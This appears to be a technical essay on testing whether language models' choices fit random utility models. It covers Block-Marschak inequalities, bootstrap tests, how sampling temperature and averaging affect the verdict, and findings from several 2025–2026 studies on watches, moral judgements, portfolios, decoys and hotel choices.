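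The network has one point for every set of options, including the empty set. A route starts at the empty set and adds one option at a time, from worst to best, until it reaches the full set, so each route is a ranking. $K(x,D)$ is the flow along the step that adds *x* to form *D*. One unit of flow leaves the empty set. Because the frequencies on each menu add up to 1, the flow into every set between the empty set and the full set equals the flow out of it. If no step has a negative flow, one can divide the unit among the routes, and the amount on each route is the probability of that ranking. In the three-ranking example, half the flow adds c, then b, then a, so a-b-c has probability 0.5.

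For *n* options, there are $n2^{n-1}$ inequalities, which is 12 for three options, 32 for four and about 2.4 million for the 18 watches in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The watches have about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, so the inequalities describe the same set of frequencies much more briefly.

Falmagne's result requires data from every menu, which few studies have. Kono and colleagues show that when some frequencies are missing, checking the quantities that can still be calculated may not be enough, and they derive further conditions on sums and differences of these quantities. Chang and colleagues treat the missing frequencies as unknowns, so the data fit if some set of values for them satisfies every inequality.

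Regularity limits the full-menu frequencies in both examples of pair frequencies, even when the tester has no data for {a, b, c}. With pair frequencies of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.45, a can have a frequency of at most 0.55 in the full menu, and b and c at most 0.20 each. These limits add up to 0.95, but the full-menu frequencies must add up to 1, so none can satisfy regularity. In the cycle with pair frequencies of 2/3, each option can have at most 1/3, so the only way to complete the data is to give each option exactly 1/3.

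### Distance to the nearest frequencies that fit

A pass or fail does not say how badly the frequencies fail. A common measure is the distance from the observed frequencies $\hat p$ to the nearest set of frequencies that some distribution over rankings could produce:

$$d(\hat p)=\min_{p}\sqrt{\sum_{x,D}\big(\hat p(x,D)-p(x,D)\big)^2}$$

The minimum is over all frequencies *p* that fit. For 0.80, 0.80 and 0.45, the nearest such frequencies are about 0.783, 0.783 and 0.433, which add up to 2. The distance is 0.041 if the sum counts both options in each pair. *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) describes a test statistic equal to the squared distance multiplied by the number of observations. The statistic is zero exactly when the observed frequencies fit.

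The distance is a sum over every option on every menu, so a study with thousands of menus can have a much larger distance than a study with three, even if the larger study's individual frequencies are closer to a fit. Distances for two models are easiest to compare when both were tested on the same menus with the same settings.

### Allowing for sampling error

Sampled frequencies differ from the true ones, so a system whose true frequencies fit a distribution over fixed rankings can still produce data that don't fit one. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) found that the estimated choices of British households did not fit any population of consistent shoppers, but the departure was small enough to be due to chance.

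In a test of a single triangle condition with 100 independent replies per pair, the total of 2.05 has a standard error of about 0.075. The excess of 0.05 is two thirds of that, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. (A p-value is the probability of a departure at least this large if the true frequencies only just met the condition.) With 2,000 replies per pair, the standard error falls to 0.017 and the p-value to about 0.002. A tester would need about 1,400 replies per pair for an 80% chance of rejecting the condition at the 5% level.

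Tests that combine many menus usually rely on the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the replies already collected. A valid test requires an estimate of how far samples would fall from the set of frequencies that fit if the true frequencies were in that set. Comparing the observed distance with the distances of the new samples would give the wrong answer, because those samples scatter around the observed frequencies, which are already outside the set, so many would be even further from it.

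Kitamura and Stoye's method therefore centres the new samples on the nearest frequencies that fit. It adds each new sample's deviation from the observed frequencies to these fitted frequencies, then measures how far the result is from fitting. If few of these distances are as large as that of the observed frequencies, sampling error is unlikely to explain the misfit.

The method also needs an adjustment for the edge of the set, where a small change in the frequencies can change which conditions matter. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) describes a bootstrap that uses a slightly smaller set, in which every permitted type of chooser has at least a small weight. For *N* observations, these minimum weights add up to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, or about 0.08 when *N* is 1,000, and they shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

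Chang and colleagues use a different bootstrap, which is easier to program because it solves the same distance problem every time. For each new sample $\hat p^*$, based on *n* observations, it calculates

$$D^*=\frac{d(\hat p+\epsilon Z^*)-d(\hat p)}{\epsilon},\qquad Z^*=\sqrt n\,(\hat p^*-\hat p)$$

with $\epsilon$ equal to $n^{-1/3}$. $D^*$ estimates how much sampling error of that kind would change the distance. The p-value is the share of samples in which $D^*$ is at least $\sqrt n\,d(\hat p)$. In the triangle example with 100 replies per pair, this again gives about 0.25.

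Failing to reject a fit is weak evidence that the fit holds when there are few choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* collected up to 15 choices from each person for each pair drawn from five items, and used statistical software for further analysis only when the percentages failed the triangle conditions. With 15 choices, the margin of error for a frequency near one half is about 25 percentage points, so a person whose true frequencies violate the conditions could easily pass.

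Reading token probabilities directly removes sampling error, so the software only has to allow for rounding. A total of 2.001 would then be a real violation for that prompt, although a trivial one. The size of the violation and whether it persists when the prompt is reworded become more informative than a p-value.

### Averaging before the test

Averaging over prompts can hide a failure to fit but cannot create one, as with an ensemble that draws a member at random. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) proves that averaging two sets of choice frequencies also averages their Block-Marschak quantities, so the average satisfies the inequalities whenever both sets do, and may satisfy them even when one or both sets do not.

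When data are averaged, failing the test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. Chang and colleagues shuffled the watches for every query, so their frequencies are averages over listing orders. If each model's choices had fitted a distribution over fixed rankings under every order, the averages would have fitted too. The averages failed the test, so the choices must fail to fit under at least some orders.

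Averaging two sets of choices that each satisfy weak stochastic transitivity can produce a set that violates it. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set follows the order a-b-c, with $P_{ab}$ = 0.9, $P_{bc}$ = 0.6 and $P_{ac}$ = 0.9. Another follows b-c-a, with corresponding values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majority choices form a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a) that neither set contains.

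### Why the computation becomes hard

Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether frequencies fit a distribution over fixed rankings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the problem grows. The immediate difficulty is the number of rankings. For 13 options, a list of all the rankings would take about 60.7 gigabytes, even with only one bit for each pair of options in each ranking. The bootstrap adds more computation because it requires solving a new distance problem for each sample, and there are often thousands of samples.

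Column generation is one way to avoid listing every ranking. The program starts with a few rankings, finds the mix of them closest to the data, and searches for another ranking that would improve the fit. It repeats this until no other ranking would improve it. Finding the next ranking is slow, and Chang and colleagues speed it up by treating it as a search for the best route through the network of sets. On one dataset of human choices among 25 options, with 10,000 bootstrap samples, this cut the running time from 57 hours to 25 minutes. When the data cover a larger share of the possible menus, they use a different method based on the Block-Marschak inequalities.

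Memory now limits the number of options. On a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, their programs handle up to 24 options with the inequality method and up to 35 with the route method.

A test on a small set of options could miss a violation that a larger set would expose. Chang and colleagues compared the full set of 25 options with 1,000 random subsets of 13, leaving out the menu that contained all 25. The full set gave a p-value of 0.143, and the subsets had a median p-value of 0.423. Neither figure is strong evidence against a fit.

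### How temperature changes the verdict

All these tests use choice frequencies, which depend on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses a and b with frequencies 0.4 and 0.6 from {a, b}, and a, b and c with frequencies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 from {a, b, c}. Adding c leaves a's frequency unchanged, so regularity holds for a. If the model chooses each option half the time from {a, c} and from {b, c}, a distribution over rankings fits all four menus. The table shows a's frequency at other temperatures, calculated from each menu's original logits.

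| Temperature | a from {a, b} | a from {a, b, c} | Regularity for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | Holds |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Holds |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | Fails |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.61 | Fails |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Fails |

This happens because adding c reverses the order of the logits for a and b. With two options, b has a higher logit than a, but with three, a has the highest. At temperature zero, the model therefore switches from always choosing b to always choosing a when c is added. Higher temperatures make the reversal less visible in the choice frequencies, and at temperatures of 1 and above it can no longer be detected from them.

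Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a test harder to pass. The table shows the same conversion for pair frequencies of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.45.

| Temperature | a over b, and b over c | c over a | Total | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.81 | Holds |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.05 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.28 | Fails |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 2.30 | Fails |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Holds |

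At temperature zero, the model always follows the order a-b-c, so a single ranking fits. Raising the temperature a little adds errors to the closest pair, a and c, while the other two choices remain almost certain. No mix of rankings fits this pattern of concentrated errors, described earlier. Above a temperature of about 1.14, the other pairs vary enough for a mix to fit again. A tester who tried only temperatures 0 and 2 would miss the failure between them.

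Temperature doesn't affect whether a model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity if each pair has one prompt and a one-token answer, because changing the temperature never moves a two-way choice frequency across one half. Song and colleagues calculated the choice probabilities of 20 models at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. In a design like theirs, temperature can change the results for stricter transitivity thresholds and for whether the frequencies fit a mix of rankings, but it can change the result for the weak condition only if the tester combines frequencies from different prompts before testing. For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses option A over option B with frequencies of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30 under three wordings, an average of 0.52. At a temperature of 0.5, the average falls to 0.44, and the majority switches to B.

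### Why any logits pass at a high enough temperature

Raising the temperature far enough makes the choices from any menus fit, provided the logits are finite, the software doesn't truncate, and the tester counts only valid answers. As the temperature rises, the frequency of each option on a menu of *m* options approaches 1/*m*. A system that drew every ranking with equal probability would produce exactly these uniform frequencies. For *n* options in total, the Block-Marschak quantity for an option on a menu of *m* would be

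$$K(x,D)=\frac{(n-m)!\,(m-1)!}{n!}$$

The numerator counts the orderings that put every option outside the menu above *x* and every other option in the menu below it. The result is always greater than zero. With three options, for example, it is 1/3 for first place, 1/6 for second place behind one particular rival, and 1/3 for last place.

Each Block-Marschak quantity is a sum of finitely many frequencies, so it changes smoothly with the temperature. All the quantities approach positive values as the temperature rises, which means they are all positive above some temperature. By Falmagne's theorem, some distribution over fixed rankings then fits the frequencies. This would hold even for a program that used unrelated logits for each menu, but only because the added noise had hidden nearly every other pattern in its choices.

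With 18 options, the required temperature may be far above OpenAI's maximum of 2. The smallest quantity under uniform choice is then about 1 in 440,000, so even slight departures from uniform frequencies could make it negative.

### Choosing and reporting the temperature

A test of how a deployed assistant behaves should use the assistant's actual temperature and truncation settings, because violations caused by the sampler affect users as much as those caused by the logits. A test of the model itself should normally use the settings recommended earlier, a temperature of 1 without truncation. Wasson and colleagues chose 1.0 for the hosted models so that the probabilities would match the models' unscaled distributions.

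A temperature of 1 is a convention, though, and has no special connection to preference. If one model's logits are twice another's on every menu, the first model at a temperature of 2 produces the same frequencies as the second at 1. With the logits from the regularity example, the second model would pass at a temperature of 1 and the first would fail. Comparing models at one temperature therefore mixes differences in consistency with differences in the scale of their logits.

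Testing a range of temperatures avoids part of this problem. For one-token answers, a tester who has the token probabilities can calculate the answer frequencies at every temperature without new queries, but if the model reasons before answering, the tester has to sample new replies at each temperature.

The tester should choose the main temperature before seeing the results, since the same logits can pass at one temperature and fail at another. The write-up should state the main temperature, the distance and p-value at that temperature, any truncation, how invalid answers were treated, and the range of temperatures over which the logits fail the test. In the triangle example, that range is from just above zero to about 1.14. It is also useful to report weak stochastic transitivity for each prompt, because readers can compare it across studies that used different temperatures.

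Chang and colleagues describe the menus, number of queries and prompt they used to test two language models, but not the sampling temperature. Readers can't tell whether the same models would fit at another temperature, or how much of the measured distance comes from the sampler. If a hosted service hides its settings or ignores the tester's, the tester should report the temperature as unknown, and the result applies only to that service on the dates of the test.

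## What the tests have found in language models

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models choose by fixed rankings. Chang and colleagues rejected the idea for both models they tested. Wasson and colleagues rejected it for most of their sets of choices, but four of their five models passed when they averaged the sets. Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models ranked portfolios with almost no contradictions, but the odds of choosing one portfolio over another changed when a worse one was added. The researchers asked different questions and combined the answers in different ways, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

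| | Chang and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues | Buchanan and Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 18 Apple Watches | Seven moral violations per set | Portfolios with different return and risk |
| Menus | 8,807, including every pair and triple | All 21 pairs in each set | Pairs, some with a worse third asset added |
| Temperature | Not stated | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning first | Not stated | No | No |
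| Order of options | Shuffled, then pooled | Each order tested separately, then averaged | Position effect removed |

### Choosing a watch

Chang and colleagues told each model that it was buying a watch for itself with its own money and had to reply with the number of one option. In their sample menu, a 46mm black watch costs \$329 and a 42mm rose gold one costs \$299. After 2,000 queries on each menu, the distance to the nearest frequencies that fit was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both p-values were zero to three decimal places. Their Block-Marschak method took about two minutes per model, while older methods had not finished after 24 hours.

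A distance of 13.39 is hard to interpret because it combines roughly 73,000 frequencies. If every frequency were off by the same amount, the error would be about 5 percentage points for Luna and a little under 3 for DeepSeek. These errors are substantial because the average frequency is only about 12%, as the typical menu has around nine watches.

The unstated sampling settings may have contributed, but a top-p of 0.95 could not by itself explain Luna's result. For a one-token answer, it removes at most 5% of a menu's probability and gives it to the remaining options, which moves that menu's frequencies by a distance of at most 0.07. Because the squares of the distances add, the total over 8,807 menus is at most 6.6, which is below the 95% interval for Luna's distance (11.9 to 14.8). DeepSeek's interval is 5.5 to 9.0, so truncation could in principle explain its failure, but only if nearly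 every menu were close to the worst case. A low temperature is harder to rule out for either model because it can have much larger effects.

Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek departs less from fixed rankings than Luna does, a difference significant at the 10% level. But DeepSeek's choices also seem to be more random. The half-width of each interval estimates sampling error, which grows as replies become more varied. The widths imply that two replies to the same menu name different watches about 47% of the time for Luna and 71% for DeepSeek. Choices closer to an even split are easier to fit with fixed rankings, so DeepSeek's smaller departure may come from noisier choices rather than more consistent preferences.

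### Judging moral violations

Wasson and colleagues showed each model pairs of one-sentence situations and asked which was morally worse. In one pair, the choice was between a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and an American ambassador in Britain joking about how stupid Americans are. The situations came in six sets of decreasing severity. Each set had seven situations, one for each moral principle, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. Testing five models with two presentation orders gave 60 choice sets.

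In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the majority choices followed a single ranking. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, only 0.24% of sets would have such a ranking. But the choices matched one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets (13%), six of which came from GPT-5.2.

A distribution over rankings fitted 13 of the 60 sets (22%). GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed this test in five of their 12 sets each, Grok 4.1 Fast in three, and Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. The 13 may include some near misses, because exact token probabilities can fail the test by a tiny amount and the paper doesn't state the numerical tolerance it allowed.

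Swapping which situation came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, deliberately running over a squirrel dropped from the worst of the seven violations to the second mildest. Changes between the six severity sets are less worrying, because the situations are different and a model may have good reason to rank them differently.

### Why averaging made four models fit

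Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets and repeated the tests. Every model except Llama 4 had a single majority order and fitted a distribution over rankings. These four models all ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini passed even though none of its 12 sets had passed individually.

This happens because the set of frequencies that fit is convex. An average of frequencies that fit always fits too, but frequencies that fail in opposite directions can also average to one that fits.

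Suppose that under one presentation order, a model always chooses a over b and b over c, but chooses c over a 40% of the time. These three frequencies add up to 2.4, which exceeds the triangle condition's limit of 2. Under the other order, the model always chooses b over a and c over b, but chooses a over c 40% of the time, so these frequencies also add up to 2.4. Averaged over the two orders, every pair is split evenly, which satisfies the condition, and a tester who looked only at the averages would conclude that the model is indifferent between all three options.

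A pooled pass therefore doesn't show whether the separate sets fit, although a pooled failure, as in the watch experiment, does show that at least one of them doesn't. The four models' pooled results are poor evidence of a shared moral hierarchy, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's own sets. Human raters had also judged the physical harms to be worse than the acts of disloyalty in all six severity sets, so the models' agreement on the pooled ranking may reflect how bad these particular examples were and not how much weight the models give each principle.

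Pooling results from both orders can hide very large order effects in product choices too. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), being listed first raised a product's chance of selection by 90 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect for people was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If a tester averaged GPT-4.1 Nano's choices over both orders, nearly every pair would look close to a tie.

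### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster's transitivity index measures whether a model that favours portfolio a over b and b over c also favours a over c. The average ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so preference cycles were rare.

These scores can't be compared directly with the much lower 60% of moral choice sets that followed a single order, because the units are different. Each moral set contains 35 triples, and one cycle fails the whole set. If every triple independently had a 98% chance of being consistent, only about half the sets would pass, though this is a rough guide because the triples share pairs. Buchanan and Foster also used mirrored menus to remove the position effect before testing, whereas the 60% comes from testing each order of the options separately.

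The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If adding a plainly worse asset changes the log-odds between the original two by *D*, the index is

$$\frac{2}{1+\exp(|D|)}$$

which equals 1 if the odds don't change.

A low score rejects the Luce rule, under which adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Other random utility models allow those odds to change, as in McFadden's example of the pony and the bicycles. The index leaves out how often the model chose the added asset, which a tester needs to know to check whether the choices also violate regularity.

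The index also falls as a model's logit differences grow. If the added asset shifts the relative value of the other two by the equivalent of one percentage point of expected return, Gemma 4's log-odds change by 1.48, giving a score of 0.37. Llama 3.1 8B's log-odds change by only 0.039, giving a score of 0.98. Dividing each model's change in log-odds by its response to one point of return puts the seven open models on a common scale. The figures are approximate because they come from the average scores.

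| Model | Independence index | Change in log-odds | Log-odds per point of return | Change in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
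| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

On this scale, Gemma 4 has the smallest change of the seven models and Llama 3.1 8B the second largest. Llama's high score comes mostly from its logits responding weakly to everything in the menu. The index is still a fair guide to how much an extra asset will change a model's choices at a temperature of 1, but a poor way to compare how stable the models' valuations are.

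### Decoys and other added options

Marketing researchers have known since 1982 that adding an inferior product can make people more likely to choose the product it most resembles. This is the attraction effect, and the inferior product is called a decoy. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that no random utility model can produce this effect, because it violates regularity.

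*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the nursing example, one candidate has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and a rival has six and three. The decoy has two and five, which makes it worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the rival at patient care. When such a decoy was added, GPT-3.5 chose the first candidate more often in all six jobs, and GPT-4 did so in five. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, GPT-4 showed the effect once the decoy had the same degree as the first candidate. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

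The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 or read token probabilities, and averaged over all six orders of the candidates. If the choices met the condition under every order, their average would meet it too, by convexity, so position bias alone could not then have created the violation. For GPT-3.5, the effect was larger when the decoy was the same gender as the favoured candidate. These models are now old, but the result is clear evidence against fixed rankings in them.

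Valkanova and Yordanov also found that candidates worse than both others had little influence. This seems to contradict Buchanan and Foster's result, since their added assets were also worse than both originals. The results may differ because the hiring study averaged positive and negative changes, while the independence index uses their absolute size. If an added option favours a in one menu and b in another, the average change may be close to zero even though both menus violate regularity.

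Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls, most of which asked Jev to classify customers' requests. They concentrated on texts where the right label and the strongest wrong label each had a non-negligible probability, and measured how adding another label changed the log-odds between those two.

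Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two. An unrelated news topic received at most 0.1% of the probability, but it typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 after Rajput and colleagues subtracted the variation between identical calls. A shift of that size would move an even split to about 55–45. Because the added label takes so little probability, a shift this large must make one of the original two more likely, which violates regularity for that text.

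By contrast, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label reduced the right label's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the Luce rule predicts about 0.49. Most of the paraphrase's average probability of 0.124 came from the original wrong label, much as the second bicycle takes its share from the first. These averages violate independence but not regularity, so a distribution over rankings could produce them. However, they are pooled over many texts, and the results for individual texts may not fit such a distribution.

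Jev showed no attraction effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took some of that answer's probability instead of increasing it. This need not conflict with the hiring results, because a similar label is not a visibly worse version of the original, as a less experienced candidate is.

Rajput and colleagues also tried to make the odds independent of the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The odds then barely changed with the list, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. At least in classification, the model may break the Luce rule because of comparisons between options that also help it answer correctly.

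The effect may also appear when models make a series of choices. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports a simulation of drivers in which adding a third road that only 2% of them used raised the second road's share from 69% to 74%. In another comparison, the second road's share rose from 55% to 66%. The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept, and the shares come from a learning process, so they are weaker evidence than repeated answers to a fixed menu.

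### What the disagreements depend on

The difference between tasks is probably due in part to how close the options are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers written by other models, and found that its judgements became less consistent as those models became closer in quality. Wasson and colleagues grouped situations of similar severity, so the options were likely to be close. Many of the portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's study differ widely in return and risk, and the prompt includes both numbers. A model may therefore rank portfolios well and still have no stable ranking of moral violations.

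Longer menus may add a problem that doesn't appear in pairs. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as a list grew, models put more of their probability on the options near the top, wherever the right answer was. Reversing the numbers beside the options didn't change this. Suppose a model never chooses a certain watch from any pair, but always takes the first item in a list of 18. If the order is random, the watch will come first in one list out of 18, so its frequency rises from zero to 5.6%, which violates regularity. This effect could have contributed to the failures Chang and colleagues found, but they report a single distance for all menus together, so their result can't confirm it. However, *PriceBench* predicted choices from five options using estimates from pairs, so the effect may be small in short lists.

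Some of the main results in Wasson and colleagues' study depend on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, each model would always make its majority choice. If there were no ties, the 36 sets with a single majority order would then be the only ones that fit a distribution over rankings, which is 60% of the sets instead of 22%. At a high enough temperature, all 60 sets would fit. The share of sets with a single majority order is 60% at every temperature.

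Context can also affect choices without random sampling. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked twelve models each question once at temperature zero, and found that they chose premium products more often when the prompt emphasised pleasure than when it emphasised practical use. This change in ranking may be reasonable, since the reason for buying something affects which product is best.

There is much less evidence about reasoning. Wasson and colleagues switched it off, Buchanan and Foster used models without it, and the watch experiment's description doesn't mention it. A forum post, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. When choosing between two sales leads, a model would pick an 80% chance of a \$300 job over a 20% chance of a \$1,400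 job, but when asked in a separate session what each lead was worth, it put a higher price on the second. A fixed ranking of the two leads can't produce both answers. To test whether deliberation makes choices more consistent, Wasson and colleagues suggest comparing first-token probabilities with full written answers and with answers from models that reason.

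## Deciding what a fitted distribution says about the system

When a model's choices fit a distribution over rankings, or come close, researchers often estimate a utility for each option, a number meant to measure how much the model values it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. Whether these conclusions follow depends on how researchers calculate the utilities and on what else could have produced the same choices.

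### How researchers fit utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues use Thurstone's model, in which each outcome's utility follows its own bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A logit model uses Gumbel noise instead of a bell curve, which gives the softmax formula. In both cases, a program searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

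Suppose a model chooses a over b in 70% of replies, b over c in 60% and a over c in 65%, with the same number of replies for each pair. In a logit model, a utility gap of 0.85 between a and b matches the 70%, and a gap of 0.41 between b and c matches the 60%, but together they imply that a beats c 78% of the time, not the observed 65%. The best-fitting utilities are 0.84 for a, 0.21 for b and 0 for c. They predict 65%, 55% and 70%, so each prediction is off by 5 points.

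A distribution over rankings would fit these three frequencies exactly, because they satisfy both triangle conditions. A single utility scale for all the options is more restrictive. In Thurstone's model with independent variation, the option with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, so the majority choices must follow a single order. A poor fit to such a scale therefore doesn't rule out a mix of rankings.

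Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, presented the options in both orders and combined the counts. Their program selected which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes with similar estimated means and few comparisons so far. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

### Why strength of preference and temperature trade off

Choices reveal only the ratio of utility differences to noise. In the logit model, a 70–30 split could come from a utility gap of 0.42 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.85 at 1, or 1.69 at 2. Thurstone's model has the same problem, since multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

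The portfolio question shows how much this matters. Buchanan and Foster give a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, the utility

$$V=\mu-\gamma(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where γ measures risk aversion. Portfolio A, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, has a utility of 5 − 125γ. Portfolio B, with 12% and 20%, has 12 − 544γ. B is therefore better unless γ exceeds 7/419, or 0.0167. The estimates for the twelve models run from about 0.003 to 0.011, so all of them are risk averse but all should rank B higher. The invented model that chose A 70% of the time would have to be more risk averse than any of them, if risk were its reason.

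If we use the fitted values and ignore position effects, then at a temperature of 1 Llama 3.1 8B would choose B about 53% of the time and Gemma 4 would choose it more than 99.9% of the time. Both models rank the options the same way, but Llama's logits respond far less to utility.

Temperature cancels out of the estimate of risk aversion, as the formula for the log-odds shows. If κ is the rise in the logit for each unit of utility, the log-odds of one portfolio over another are

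$$\frac{\kappa}{T}\,\Delta\mu-\frac{\kappa\gamma}{T}\,\Delta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where Δ means the difference between the two. Dividing the coefficient on the second difference by the coefficient on the first, and changing the sign, leaves γ. For Gemma 4, the coefficients are about 1.48 and −0.006 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 both would double, and γ would still be 0.004.

Buchanan and Foster derived this result algebraically and ran every test at a temperature of 1, so they recommend repeating the estimate at other temperatures to check it. The ratio could still change if the provider truncates the distribution or if the tester averages frequencies over prompts before fitting.

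### Temperature checks in three studies

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their procedure at several temperatures with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. For GPT-4o, changing the number of replies per prompt made more difference than changing the temperature.

However, a correlation doesn't change when all the utilities in one set are multiplied by the same positive number. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 correlate perfectly with utilities of 0, 2 and 6. In a logit model with the noise held fixed, the middle option would beat the bottom one 73% of the time with the smaller numbers and 88% with the larger. The check is good evidence that temperature preserved the order and relative spacing of the outcomes, but it can't show whether the apparent strength of the preferences changed.

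Helzner (2026) measured the scale directly in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*. GPT-4o assessed insurance claims one at a time, then read its own assessments and chose one claim to send for investigation. In one problem, the claims included a sports injury, hail damage that matched the weather records, and a \$60,000 theft from business premises with no forced entry and cameras that didn't work. GPT-4o picked the theft in all three orders Helzner tried. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five temperatures between 0 and 1.5 and used them to estimate the model's sensitivity, meaning how sharply its choices concentrated on the claims with the highest expected utility.

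Sensitivity fell by about 31 for each unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from 8 to 66. When Helzner repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperatures from 0 to 1, the sensitivity estimates were about 74, 55, 77, 74 and 57, with no clear trend. The wider project gave both models bets on urns with partly unknown contents. Temperature had a detectable effect in two of the four combinations of model and task.

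With fixed logits and a one-token choice, sensitivity should be inversely proportional to temperature. Claude's estimated sensitivity was 55 at a temperature of 0.2, so it should have been 11 at 1.0, but it was 57. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true value could have fallen substantially, though there is also reason to expect a smaller fall than inverse proportionality predicts. Sensitivity reflects every departure from the fitted utilities, including problems where the model reliably picks a claim that the formula ranks lower. Those reliable departures remain at temperature zero, which is why the estimate there is finite. If Claude's logits strongly favoured one claim in most problems, random sampling would have added few departures.

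Temperature could also have affected the choices through the written assessments. A higher temperature changes what GPT-4o writes about each claim, and GPT-4o reads that text when it chooses. Helzner's design measures the combined effect on both steps, so the decline may not come only from noise in the final choice.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a logit model to answers that language models gave at temperature zero, where there should be almost no randomness to explain. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro 240 questions, each a choice between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and extras such as access to the hotel club.

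Reusens and colleagues explain that the error term in this model stands for unexplained variation between questions rather than between repeats of one question, which should normally produce the same answer. If the fitted formula gives a room a probability of 80%, the language model should choose the favoured room in about 80% of *different* questions with the same utility gap. The 80% doesn't measure how often the language model would choose that particular room if the same question were repeated, which might be in all of 100 repeats or in none.

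The scale therefore measures how well the formula predicts the answers. Gemini's choices followed the listed features more closely than Llama's, which makes all of Gemini's coefficients larger. Its coefficient on price was about 11 times Llama's, but this doesn't mean that price had 11 times as much weight relative to the other features. To compare the models, Reusens and colleagues divided the coefficient on each feature by the coefficient on price, which gives a willingness to pay. For club access, it was HK\$849 for Gemini, HK\$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK\$1,874 for Llama, compared with HK\$437 for hotel guests in an earlier study.

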